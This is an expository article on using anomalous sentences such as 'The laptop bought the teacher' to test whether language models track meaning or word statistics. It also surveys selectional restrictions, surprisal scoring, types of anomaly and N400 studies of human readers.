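# Testing language models with anomalous sentences: meaning or surface form?

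## What anomalous sentences are meant to reveal about a language model

An anomalous sentence is a grammatical sentence whose content is senseless, impossible or highly implausible. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop" but describes an impossible purchase. Researchers give pairs like this to language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and check whether a model treats the two sentences differently. They want to know whether the model responds to what a sentence means or only to which words usually occur together.

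Linguists and psychologists used anomalous sentences long before language models existed. They showed them to human readers and recorded, among other things, the N400, a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits its context badly. Many of the sentences in today's model tests come straight from those experiments. Engineers have a more practical interest. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, point out that people who clean training text or screen a model's output for fabrications need to detect anomalous sentences, and that a filter that mistakes unusual sentences for senseless ones throws away valid text.

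### Why ordinary text is uninformative

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from research on human readers, the unfinished sentence "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy ...". "Hair" is an unsurprising next word and "car" is a more surprising one. Someone who knows what people do with shampoo would predict "hair", but a table recording only how often "hair" appears near "shampoo" would yield the same prediction. The correct prediction therefore doesn't show which method produced it.

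Meaning and word statistics tend to agree because people mostly write about things that happen or could happen, so a large body of text preserves a great deal about how events go. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued in the 1950s that words used in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) uses that idea as an experimental control. Its participants see an invented verb, "blorked", and the experimenters vary the nouns around it. The more those nouns resemble the ones that usually appear with a known English verb, the more a participant can guess about what "blorked" means. The agreement is limited, though, because how often writers report an event is a poor guide to how often it occurs, as Kauf and colleagues note.

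Anomalous sentences distinguish a model's sensitivity to meaning from its sensitivity to surface form. The words in "The laptop bought the teacher" are plausible together, since laptops, teachers and buying appear in the same sorts of texts. To detect the anomaly, a model has to identify the laptop as the buyer.

### Chomsky's sentence

The best-known anomalous sentence in linguistics is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, set it beside the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English recognises that only the original is grammatical. Speakers read the original with normal sentence intonation and the reversed string like a list of unrelated words, and they learn and recall the original more easily.

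Chomsky drew two conclusions from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". The first was that "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful", since a sentence can have perfect grammar and make no sense. The second was that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically likely". He assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse, so a statistical model would reject both on identical grounds, even though only the first is grammatical. Similarly, a speaker may never have encountered "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows at once that English allows only "whale" there.

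The statistical argument has held up less well than the one about meaning. Sprouse et al. replied that it fails for the very strings Chomsky chose, because the reversed string is about 38 times less probable than the original when probability is estimated from trigrams (three-word sequences). Even a crude statistical model, then, need not treat the two as equally remote from English. Chomsky's broader claim does not depend on that pair. Chomsky wrote that if strings were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) derive much the same prediction from their own formal account. They also remark that the famous sentence had a low probability "at least when it was originally coined". Textbooks have quoted it ever since, so it is a poor item for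 testing a model trained on them.

Anomaly tests assume that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. A researcher can therefore vary sense while keeping grammar fixed, or vary both independently. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) varies both, using a dataset called SCaMP. The dataset has a plausible version and an implausible version, each containing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Every sentence in the implausible version pairs a verb with the wrong kind of noun.

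### Selectional restrictions

Chomsky was interested in grammar, and his example does not explain what is wrong with saying that ideas sleep. *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) proposed a mechanism, starting from a thought experiment in which an anonymous letter contains only the sentence "The paint is silent". English speakers will find the sentence odd, but people who have a complete grammar of English and do not speak the language will see nothing wrong with it, because it has the same structure as "The street is wide". Noticing the oddity therefore requires knowledge beyond grammar.

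Katz and Fodor put that knowledge in the dictionary. In their theory each sense of a word carries markers such as (Human) or (Physical Object), and many senses also carry a selectional restriction, a requirement on the kind of thing the word combines with. For the verb "hits" they give two senses:

- "Collides with an impact", as in "The rock hits the ground with a thud". The subject must be a higher animal, a physical object or a whole that the language contrasts with its parts. The object must be a physical object.
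- "Strikes with a blow or missile", as in "The man hits the ground with a rock". The subject must be a human or a higher animal, and both the object and the instrument must be physical objects.

A set of rules then combines the words of a sentence step by step and discards every combination that violates a restriction. In "The man hits the colorful ball", "ball" could mean a round object, a cannonball or a dance. The rules discard the dance sense because a social event is not a physical object. The two remaining senses of "ball" are each compatible with both senses of "hits", so the sentence has four readings. If "the idea" replaces "the man", the sentence has no readings, because an idea cannot be the subject of "hits" in either sense. Katz and Fodor define a sentence with no readings as semantically anomalous.

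The theory explains the laptop example well, because a buyer has to be a person or something that acts like one. "The pilot amazed the airplane" fails in the same way, because whoever is amazed must be able to feel. That sentence comes from a set of older psycholinguistic materials that Li, Zhu and colleagues gave to language models in *How is BERT surprised?* (2021).

*Selection and Information*, which gives "The number two is blue" as its example of an anomaly, still calls Katz and Fodor's theory influential, but researchers now more often speak of selectional preferences, which come in degrees. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates the idea with the preference of "breathe" for "dentist" as its subject. It also distinguishes preference from plausibility, because a test of plausibility puts more weight on events that are atypical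 but possible. One can estimate a preference by counting words in text, which brings the idea much closer to what a language model does.

### How a language model scores a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Most current models do it one word at a time. Given the words so far, the model produces a probability for each possible next word, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these:

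P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In a full treatment the model also assigns a probability to stopping after the last word.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10, since each extra bit halves the probability. Hale (2001) introduced the measure to the study of reading in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, which proposed that the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal. Readers should therefore have trouble with "fell" in "the horse raced past the barn fell", because it rules out the analysis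 that had seemed most likely.

The surprisals of the words add up to a score for the sentence, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Position | Sensible sentence | Anomalous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The: 1/8, 3 bits | The: 1/8, 3 bits |
| 2 | teacher: 1/1024, 10 bits | laptop: 1/4096, 12 bits |
| 3 | bought: 1/256, 8 bits | bought: 1/16,384, 14 bits |
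| 4 | the: 1/4, 2 bits | the: 1/4, 2 bits |
| 5 | laptop: 1/512, 9 bits | teacher: 1/2048, 11 bits |
| Sum | 32 bits | 42 bits |

The 10-bit gap means that the anomalous sentence is 1,024 times less probable. Only 6 of those bits come from "bought", where the sentence violates the selectional restriction. Another 2 come from "laptop", before the sentence becomes anomalous, because in this example fewer sentences begin with "The laptop" than with "The teacher".

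Language models predict tokens rather than words. A token may be a whole word or a fragment, so "probability" might become "prob" and "ability". To score a word, researchers add up the surprisals of its tokens, as *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models* (2022) does. In *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, Pimentel and Meister (2024) showed that this sum is slightly wrong for the GPT family and many other models. Their tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the score for "teach" can include some of the probability that belongs to "teacher". When Pimentel and Meister corrected the error in two earlier analyses, the measured quantities changed but the conclusions held. The corrections largely cancel over a whole sentence, so the error matters most when researchers score a single word.

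### Minimal pairs

A sentence's raw probability score is not very informative by itself, because length and rare words lower the probability of any text. For example, a sensible sentence about an otolaryngologist can easily score lower than an absurd one about a man. Researchers therefore compare the scores of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

Researchers commonly build an anomalous sentence in one of two ways. Kauf and colleagues mostly swap the participants, as with the teacher and the laptop, so both versions contain the same words. Others replace one word. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) turns "The mouse eats crumbs" into "The letter eats crumbs", and the airplane sentence has "amazed" where the normal version has "flew". The word that makes the sentence normal or anomalous, here "letter" or "amazed",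 is called the critical word. Replacement gives the researcher an obvious place to measure, but the words being compared may differ in frequency.

Hu and colleagues give the comparison a formal footing, although their own pairs differ in grammar and not in sense. In their account the probability of a string s depends on the message m that somebody wants to convey and on whether that person makes a grammatical error, with g = 1 for no error and g = 0 for an error:

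P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. If two strings convey the same message and only one contains an error, the probability of the message, P(m), is the same for both, and the correct string should be more probable because errors are rare. In an anomaly pair, both strings are grammatical but convey different messages, so their probabilities differ mainly because of P(m), the probability that anyone would express such a message. This is close to what the researcher wants to measure, although people also leave many true and sensible things unsaid.

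Some linguists object to testing models by comparing sentences in pairs. Evelina Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from a person. Hu and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a cut-off on raw probability to work, because a grammatical sentence with an unlikely message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a likely message. This reply seems right about probabilities, but a model should still be able to judge a single sentence when asked to.

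### The logic of the test, and where to measure

For the teacher and the laptop, the reasoning comes down to three lines:

- A model that tracks only which words go together gives both sentences about the same probability, since the words are the same.
- A model that tracks meaning gives the sensible sentence the higher probability, since a teacher can buy things and a laptop cannot.
- The researcher records which sentence scores higher in each of many pairs, and compares the tally with the one half that guessing would produce.

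The prediction for surface form is too simple. Word order is part of surface form, and "teacher bought" is surely a more common sequence than "laptop bought", so a model that only counted neighbouring words could pass this item. A correct preference rules out only surface explanations based on features that the researcher has balanced across the two sentences. Researchers disagree about whether such balancing can ever establish understanding.

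Probabilities are the most direct thing to measure, and they are easiest to interpret in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Kauf and colleagues use only base models because they want to know what a model learns from patterns in language alone. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, so its probabilities come to reflect what a suitable reply looks like as well as what people tend to write.

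Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes for each token at a series of layers before it makes a prediction. The versions of BERT and its relatives that Li and colleagues studied have twelve layers above the input, each with 768 numbers per token. Li and colleagues examined these states because a probability is a single number that doesn't indicate what is wrong with a sentence. "The boy eat the sandwich" and "The house eats the sandwich" might get equally low probabilities, the first because of its grammar and the second because of its meaning.

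Finally, a researcher can ask the model directly. Olsen and Padó asked two chat models to rate sentences from 1, "nonsense", to 7, "makes sense", and to invent situations in which an odd sentence would be reasonable. This is the natural way to test a chatbot, but the answers also depend on abilities unrelated to the sentence itself. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about the structure of English as any other model and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

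## Choosing the kind of anomaly

A researcher who tests a model with anomalous sentences first has to decide what should be wrong with them. "Chilling a drink using snow" and "chilling a drink using yesterday" are both odd, but people use different knowledge to recognize each as odd. A model could do well on one kind of anomaly and badly on the other, so a single score for both is hard to interpret.

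### Five kinds of anomaly

Both phrases come from the 70 items in *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Each item begins with an everyday action and has several possible endings. After "chilling a drink using", the ordinary ending is "ice", while "snow" makes the event improbable, since it could happen but rarely does. To find "snow" odd, a reader has to know how people usually cool drinks.

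The ending "fire" makes the event impossible because fire heats things. Readers need knowledge of physical causes to notice this, but they can still imagine the event, perhaps in a story about a cold magical flame. The ending "yesterday" makes the event inconceivable, and no story could change that as long as the words keep their usual meanings. Readers can notice this without knowing anything about drinks or temperature, because they only need to know that a day is not an object somebody could use.

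Reversed roles are a different matter. In "The customer served the waitress", an example from Li and colleagues, only the assignment of roles is unusual, so a reader has to work out who served whom before world knowledge can be of any use. How odd a reversal is depends on the nouns. The main dataset of Kauf and colleagues contains 391 items, and swapping the participants has three different effects in it:

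- In 128 items a person or animal acts on a thing. Reversal mostly gives an impossible event, such as a laptop that buys a teacher.
- In 129 items both participants are animate, as in "The nanny tutored the boy". Reversal gives something unlikely that could still happen.
- In the remaining 134 items, such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback", both orders are plausible. These serve as controls.

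The last kind of anomaly is a false presupposition inside a question. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. For example, "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke (Ofra Magidor, *Category Mistakes*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Negating a sentence usually leaves its presupposition in place, so "George didn't stop smoking" also implies that he used to smoke. If he never smoked, "When did George stop smoking?" is still ordinary English, and only someone who knows about George can see the problem. Anyone who replies with a date has accepted the false presupposition, so such questions are useful for testing whether a chatbot rejects a flawed input.

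### Do people distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable?

Hu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether ordinary people recognise the difference between "fire" and "yesterday", which would be of limited use if they didn't. In the first, 149 native English speakers in the United States saw all 70 items, each with one of its four endings. They labelled every event as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense, a word chosen over "inconceivable" to avoid jargon. Someone who guessed would match the intended category a quarter of the time.

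| Intended category | Responses that matched | Most common other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | under 5% in total |
| Improbable | 55% | probable 36%, impossible 7% |
| Impossible | 63% | nonsense 24%, improbable 12% |
| Inconceivable | 83% | impossible 16% |

Participants mostly agreed with the experimenters, and when they didn't, they tended to choose a neighbouring category. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the items. The experimenters classed baking a cake inside an air fryer as improbable, though plenty of people do it. They classed washing your hair with a rainbow as impossible, but concede that it could also violate a restriction on "wash", which calls for a liquid. Participants had also read definitions and examples of the categories, and had to complete eight practice trials correctly. The experiment therefore shows that adults can apply the distinction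 once somebody has explained it, but it is less clear whether they would draw it unprompted.

In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues asked 50 people questions such as "How likely is it for someone to bake a cake inside a sigh?" Participants answered on an unmarked slider from "Extremely unlikely" to "Extremely likely", which was scored from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones. The last two were statistically indistinguishable, so people put impossible and inconceivable events in different categories even though they rated them about equally unlikely.

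Hu and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that inconceivable events differ from impossible ones in kind, much as a type error in a computer program differs from a wrong answer. A program that computes square roots can process the number 45 but will reject the word "dog", because it operates only on numbers. Likewise, a person who expects a physical object after "baking a cake inside" may stop at "a sigh" before estimating how likely the event is. A freezer is a physical object, so the person can go on to judge that the cake won't bake.

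Alternatively, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events may differ only in degree. On this view, people have only a vague sense of probability that never quite reaches zero, and they divide the scale into categories afterwards. To simplify, an improbable event might have a chance of one in a hundred, an impossible event one in a million and an inconceivable event one in a trillion.

The ratings are fairly weak evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which people read the category directly off the likelihood. One in a million and one in a trillion would both sit at the bottom of a 100-point slider, so the slider could not have registered the difference even if people felt it. Hu and colleagues allow that people may make finer distinctions, and they suggest asking participants to rank inconceivable events directly. Earlier studies found that people agree on such rankings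 for impossible events. For example, levitating a rock with your mind seems harder than levitating a feather, although nobody can do either. If people also agreed about which inconceivable events are the least likely, it would be hard to argue that the mind simply rejects them all as errors.

Hu and colleagues lean towards the view that people treat the two categories as different in kind, but they note that the statistics of language are enough to separate them, since language models' probabilities did so in a third experiment. They have no direct evidence of anything like a type error in the mind. They also tested only one kind of inconceivable sentence, in which an abstract noun appears where the action requires a physical one. "The refrigerator giggled" and "the banana is an hour long" may work differently. The first matters a good deal because it violates animacy, and such violations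 are very common in tests of language models.

### Word meaning or knowledge of the world

The type-error explanation resembles Katz and Fodor's theory, in which a selectional restriction is part of a word's dictionary entry. Their critics reply that people have no need of such an entry, because they already know what refrigerators do and don't do. A set of sentences that Tessa Warren and colleagues published in 2015 makes the disagreement concrete:

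- "Corey's hamster explored a nearby backpack and filled it with sawdust."
- "Corey's hamster entertained a nearby backpack and filled it with sawdust."
- "Corey's hamster lifted a nearby backpack and filled it with sawdust."

A hamster can explore a backpack, but nobody can entertain one, because backpacks have no feelings. This appears to follow from the meaning of "entertain". A hamster also can't lift a backpack, because hamsters are small and weak, but that is a fact about hamsters and not part of the meaning of "lift". Li and colleagues therefore classify "entertained" as a semantic anomaly and "lifted" as a commonsense one. They add that anomalies are difficult to classify, and that linguists have no widely accepted test even for distinguishing a semantic anomaly from a grammatical error.

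If selectional restrictions belong to word meaning, readers might use them sooner than other knowledge. Warren and McConnell tested this in 2007 by tracking readers' eye movements. Their sentences had three versions, in which a man used a strainer to drain the thin spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it (Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre, 2022, *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs*). *The Spaghetti with a Dark Past*, in The American Scholar, reports that a separate group of undergraduates had rated the blow-dryer and blackmail versions as equally implausible.

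Even so, readers' very first fixation on "spaghetti" was longer in the blackmail version, while the blow-dryer version slowed them down only somewhat later. They looked back at earlier words to a similar extent in both odd versions. Warren and McConnell concluded that selectional restrictions are "privileged over other kinds of knowledge in comprehension". The equal ratings make it unlikely that overall implausibility explains the difference. But the three versions also have different verbs, and "dry" goes with "spaghetti" much more readily than "blackmail" does, so some of the early effect may come from association between words.

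In other experiments, readers used world knowledge just as early. Matsuki and colleagues used the sentences about Donna and her shampoo. Washing a car with shampoo violates no restriction, yet readers slowed down at "car" from the first fixation.

Vela-Candelas and colleagues obtained a more mixed result. Forty Spanish speakers read about a journalist or a terrorist who either interviewed or kidnapped a man named Pedro. Their first-pass reading time on the verb was about the same whether the verb suited the person (342 milliseconds) or not (351). When it didn't, the time before they moved on past the verb, including any looking back, rose from 508 to 528 milliseconds, and their total reading time on it rose from 671 to 778. Vela-Candelas and colleagues take this as evidence that readers use world knowledge rapidly. The data are also compatible with a short delay, because first-pass time,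 the earliest of the three measures, barely changed.

Warren later co-wrote a paper whose title supports the critics' view, *World knowledge affects prediction as quickly as selectional restrictions do* (2016). It is about how people predict the next word, whereas the spaghetti experiment measured how they react to one that doesn't fit, so the two findings may both be right. Brain recordings have not settled the dispute either.

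Some researchers deny that there are two kinds of knowledge to compare. McRae and Matsuki, for example, define selectional restrictions as generalisations that people form from their knowledge of events. The number of restrictions supports this view. "Mail" takes only things that one can mail and "inflate" only things that one can inflate, so there might be as many restrictions as there are verbs. Magidor gives narrower examples from Hebrew, which has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks. Using the first for dates or the second for gloves sounds as wrong as other violations. Magidor raises this against Chomsky's 1965 proposal to treat violations of selectional restrictions as errors of grammar, because grammar would then need a feature for being a grape, which no other rule of grammar requires. A dictionary could more easily hold such a feature, but the verb's entry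 would then start to look like a record of what people do with grapes.

A test of a language model should include sentences of both types and report the results separately. Researchers can then find out whether a model handles "entertained" better than "lifted" without first deciding which anomaly is really about language.

### Are category mistakes meaningless?

Philosophers call sentences such as "The number two is blue" category mistakes. Most linguists appear to think, as Chomsky did in 1957, that such sentences are grammatical but have no meaning. Magidor gives several arguments that they do have meaning.

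Three arguments suggest that sentences like "Two is green" have a meaning, even though they are bizarre. First, "The thing I am thinking about is green" is unremarkable if the speaker has a pen in mind and bizarre if the speaker has the number two in mind. Whether a sentence has a meaning shouldn't depend on the occasion, so this one has a meaning in both cases. Second, "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" is a sensible report of a strange dream. If the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts, "her toothbrush is pregnant" must have a meaning to contribute. Third, any rule general enough to give a meaning to "The desk is green" will probably give one to "Two is green" too, unless somebody adds an exception.

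Metaphor provides another argument that anomalous sentences can be meaningful. When a critic calls a poem pregnant, on one influential account, the audience first grasps the literal meaning, sees that the critic can't intend it, and then arrives at the figurative one. If so, the sentence must have a literal meaning. This argument is weaker than the one from context, because other accounts of metaphor start from the meanings of single words or phrases.

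Magidor's own explanation is that category mistakes have false presuppositions. "Is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and numbers have none. This would explain why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as odd as the positive sentence, while "If numbers have colors then the number two is green" does not. It would also mean that an inconceivable sentence has the same kind of fault as the question about George's smoking, which falsely presupposes that he once smoked. One difficulty is explaining why "The number two is green" sounds like nonsense when "George stopped smoking" does not, even to people who know that he never smoked.

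*Structured Propositions, Unity, and the Sense-Nonsense Distinction* (Ion, 2018) defends the opposite view. Ion compares "Caesar is baking the number 2" with "my jacket is both completely blue and completely green". The jacket sentence describes a situation that could never occur, so it is false. The Caesar sentence describes no situation at all, because no relation between a person and a number could be baking. It therefore expresses no proposition, that is, nothing that could be true or false. According to Ion, people who think they can imagine a pregnant toothbrush are imagining a different scenario, such as a toothbrush that has come alive in a cartoon.

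The argument from context does little to undermine Ion's view, which is about what a sentence expresses on a particular occasion, not its general meaning. Magidor has a separate objection to theories of this type. Suppose a speaker who is thinking of a table says "The thing I am thinking about is green", which expresses an ordinary proposition. If the speaker had been thinking of the number two, that same proposition would have attributed a colour to a number, so propositions that do this seem to exist after all. Ion maintains that such objections do not defeat the view but admits that serious worries remain.

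This disagreement affects what counts as a mistake by a model. If category mistakes have meanings, a chatbot that finds a sensible interpretation for "washing your hair with applause" may have understood the phrase. Hu and colleagues told their human participants to take every phrase literally. They point out that it isn't obvious how to make a model do the same when measuring probabilities, since its training text is full of figurative language.

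### What papers mean by "impossible"

Researchers use the word "impossible" for different kinds of anomaly. Kauf and colleagues apply it to "The laptop bought the teacher", where the buyer is inanimate. Li and colleagues would call that sentence a semantic anomaly. Hu and colleagues apply "impossible" to baking a cake inside a freezer, and they suggest that violations of selectional restrictions correspond to inconceivable events. Warren's own studies also use the word differently. In the 2007 study, the impossible sentences were about blackmailing spaghetti, which violates a selectional restriction. In the 2015 materials, as Li and colleagues describe them, the impossible sentence is about a hamster lifting a backpack, and selectional restriction violations are a separate condition.

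The laptop sentence is hard to classify because researchers use two criteria that usually agree but here do not. The event is merely impossible if the test is whether anyone can picture it, since a cartoonist could easily draw a laptop buying a teacher. The sentence belongs with chilling a drink using yesterday if the test is whether it violates a selectional restriction. "Violation of animacy" is a safer description because it doesn't commit the researcher to either criterion. Anyone comparing two papers' results on impossible events should check the sentences first, because one paper may have used sentences about laptops buying teachers and the other sentences about cakes in freezers.

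Provided that a researcher has ruled out easier routes to the right response, success on each kind of anomaly could show the following:

| Kind of anomaly | Example | What success could show |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable event | Chilling a drink using snow | Knowledge of what people usually do |
| Impossible event | Chilling a drink using fire | Knowledge of physical causes, such as the effect of fire on temperature |
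| Inconceivable event | Chilling a drink using yesterday | Knowledge of what sort of thing a word stands for, such as an object or a time |
| Reversed roles | The customer served the waitress | Ability to work out who did what to whom, together with knowledge of who usually does it |
| False presupposition in a question | When did George stop smoking? (He never smoked.) | Knowledge of the relevant fact, and readiness to correct the question instead of answering it |

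## How human readers respond to anomalous sentences

A model's response to an anomalous sentence is hard to judge without knowing how people respond to the same sentence. Readers usually react to nonsense within half a second. But their early reactions also depend on how closely a word relates to the words around it, and they sometimes answer a faulty question without noticing the fault.

### Recording an event-related potential

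Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity while someone reads. Most of that activity is unrelated to the word on the screen, so the recording after any single word is mostly noise. Researchers therefore present many words of the same type, align the recordings at the moment each word appeared, and average them. The average voltage at each moment after the word is called an event-related potential.

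The response to a word comes at roughly the same delay every time, so averaging across trials preserves it. Unrelated activity is positive on some trials and negative on others, so it tends to cancel out. If this noise varies independently from trial to trial, averaging n trials divides its typical size by the square root of n. For example, a hypothetical 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) of noise would shrink to about 3 over 40 trials, making a 5-microvolt response visible.

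Each participant therefore has to read dozens of anomalous sentences, and the experimenter has to know exactly when the critical word appeared. Experimenters usually show the sentence one word at a time in the middle of a screen, which is not how people normally read. This seems not to matter much, since Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, note that the main effects also appear in natural prose, at other presentation speeds and with other tasks.

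### Warm bread with socks

*Reading Senseless Sentences* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1980) reported the first experiments to find the N400. Each participant silently read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second, expecting questions about them at the end. In one experiment, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a moderately odd word, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall". In another, with different participants, a random quarter ended in a strongly odd word, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter" or "He spread the warm bread with socks". Raters scored the last words from 1 (expected) to 7 (totally unexpected). Ordinary endings averaged 1.39, moderately odd ones 6.28 and strongly odd ones 6.96.

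The odd endings produced a negative wave, although earlier research gave reason to expect a positive one, the P300, which typically follows surprising stimuli of all kinds. The negative wave began about 250 milliseconds after the odd word appeared and peaked at about 400, and all 12 people who read the strongly odd sentences showed it. It was smaller for the moderately odd endings, but that comparison is between two small, separate groups of people.

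Kutas and Hillyard also ran a third experiment, in which every sentence made sense but a quarter ended in a word printed in much larger letters. These words produced a series of positive waves and no N400. Surprise alone therefore can't explain the response to "socks". Kutas and Hillyard suggested that the N400 might reflect a "second look" at a word that had interrupted the reader's understanding of the sentence.

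That suggestion fits less well with what researchers found later. Most words in a sentence produce an N400, including sensible ones, as *Category Mistakes Electrified* explains. An anomalous word produces a larger one, and researchers call the difference from a control word the N400 effect. A word can also produce a larger N400 without being anomalous. In an example from *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*, "dog" in "Don't touch the wet dog" produces a larger N400 than "paint" in "Don't touch the wet paint", though both sentences make sense.

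### Cloze probability

"Paint" differs from "dog" in being the word people expect. To measure expectation, researchers give a separate group of people the beginning of a sentence and ask for the next word. The cloze probability of a word is the proportion of them who supply it:

cloze probability = number of people who give the word ÷ number of people asked

If 24 out of 30 people continue "Don't touch the wet" with "paint", the cloze probability of "paint" is 0.8. Cloze probability is the human counterpart of a language model's next-word probability, but it is much coarser. With 30 people, the lowest score above zero is 1/30, so a mildly surprising word and an absurd one may both score zero.

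Other things being equal, a word with a higher cloze probability produces a smaller N400. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) used model surprisal to predict the N400. They stress that a supportive context makes the response smaller, but violating a prediction does not make it larger. On this view, "socks" produces a large N400 because nothing in the sentence has prepared the reader for it. A sensible word that the context hasn't prepared the reader for can also produce a large N400, so the N400 is a poor detector of anomalies.

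Words related to the expected word also produce smaller N400s than unrelated words, even when their cloze probabilities are the same, which Michaelov and Bergen describe as a general finding. For example, one set of sentences begins "The student is going to the library to borrow a" and ends in "book", "page" or "sofa". People don't borrow pages or sofas from libraries, but "page" produces a smaller N400 than "sofa".

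### Trains, peanuts and sparrows

If the N400 depended only on how related words are, it would provide little evidence about understanding. Several experiments have therefore used sentences in which relatedness conflicts with truth or with the events of a story.

In 2004, Hagoort and colleagues had 30 Dutch people read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded". People in the Netherlands know that their trains are yellow. Other versions had "white", which makes the sentence false, or "sour", which makes it senseless. Both words produced N400 effects, which began and peaked at the same time, though the effect for "sour" was slightly larger. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers do not work out what a sentence means before checking it against what they know. This counts against the idea that readers apply selectional restrictions, such as the requirement that sour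 things have a taste, before other knowledge.

"White" and "sour" are different words and could produce different responses for that reason alone, but Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) ran a similar experiment with the same critical word in every condition, and their results agreed with the earlier ones. A more serious problem is that an N400 effect for a false sentence does not prove that readers checked whether it was true. "Yellow" presumably appears near "Dutch trains" more often than "white" does, so a reader who had only learned that association could respond in the same way. The similar size of the two effects is also weak evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of knowledge alike. Neither "white" nor "sour" is expected, so both should produce a large N400 whether the sentence is false or senseless. The brain's rhythmic activity did differ between the two. Activity at 4 to 7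 cycles per second increased more for the senseless sentences, and a faster rhythm increased only for the false ones.

In *When peanuts fall in love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) tested whether a story could override an ordinary association. Outside a story, "salted" is a more typical description of a peanut than "in love", which violates a selectional restriction. But when participants listened to a cartoon-like tale about an amorous peanut, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 at its ending than "the peanut was salted", so they had evidently accepted that a peanut in this story could have feelings.

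However, a story about an amorous peanut also contains many words related to love, which could make "in love" easier to process even if nobody imagines a peanut with feelings. So the experiment shows that the wider context can override a typical association between two words, but it gives weaker evidence of how the context does this.

Negation separates truth from relatedness more clearly. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983), participants judged whether simple statements were true. The researchers looked for a negative shift between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last word, and compared this shift to the N400.

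| Statement | Truth | Are the nouns related? | Negative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | No | Larger |

Adding "not" reversed the truth of the statements but did not change the brain response. One explanation is that the early response reflects only the relation between "sparrow" and "vehicle". Fischler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the reader first considers the claim that a sparrow is a vehicle, finds that it doesn't fit, and only then applies the negation. Response times support this, because people were slower to reject false affirmative statements than to accept true ones, and slower to accept true negative statements than to reject false ones.

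The participants may also have treated these negations differently from ones in ordinary conversation, because people seldom have a reason to say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. Quantifiers give a less extreme result. In an experiment that Michaelov and Bergen describe, readers saw sentences about prosecutors accusing either defendants, who are typical targets, or sheriffs, who are not. "Defendants" produced a smaller N400 than "sheriffs" when the sentence began with "most". When it began with "few", which ought to favour the atypical target, the difference shrank but did not disappear, so readers had only partly taken "few" into account by that point.

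### Building a jacket

The experiments on relatedness leave open what a word has to be related to. It might be another word in the passage, or it might be the event that the passage describes. Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, tried to separate the two with 72 short scenarios. In one of them a blizzard has closed the schools, and the children spend the day outside "building a big" something in the front yard. The critical word was one of three:

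- "Snowman", the expected word. Across the scenarios, expected words had an average cloze probability of 0.81.
- "Jacket", which is senseless after "building" but belongs to the scene. A separate group of 45 students had listed the people and things they imagined in each scenario.
- "Towel", which is just as senseless and has no connection with snow. These words came from the lists for other scenarios, so over the whole experiment the same nouns served as both related and unrelated anomalies.

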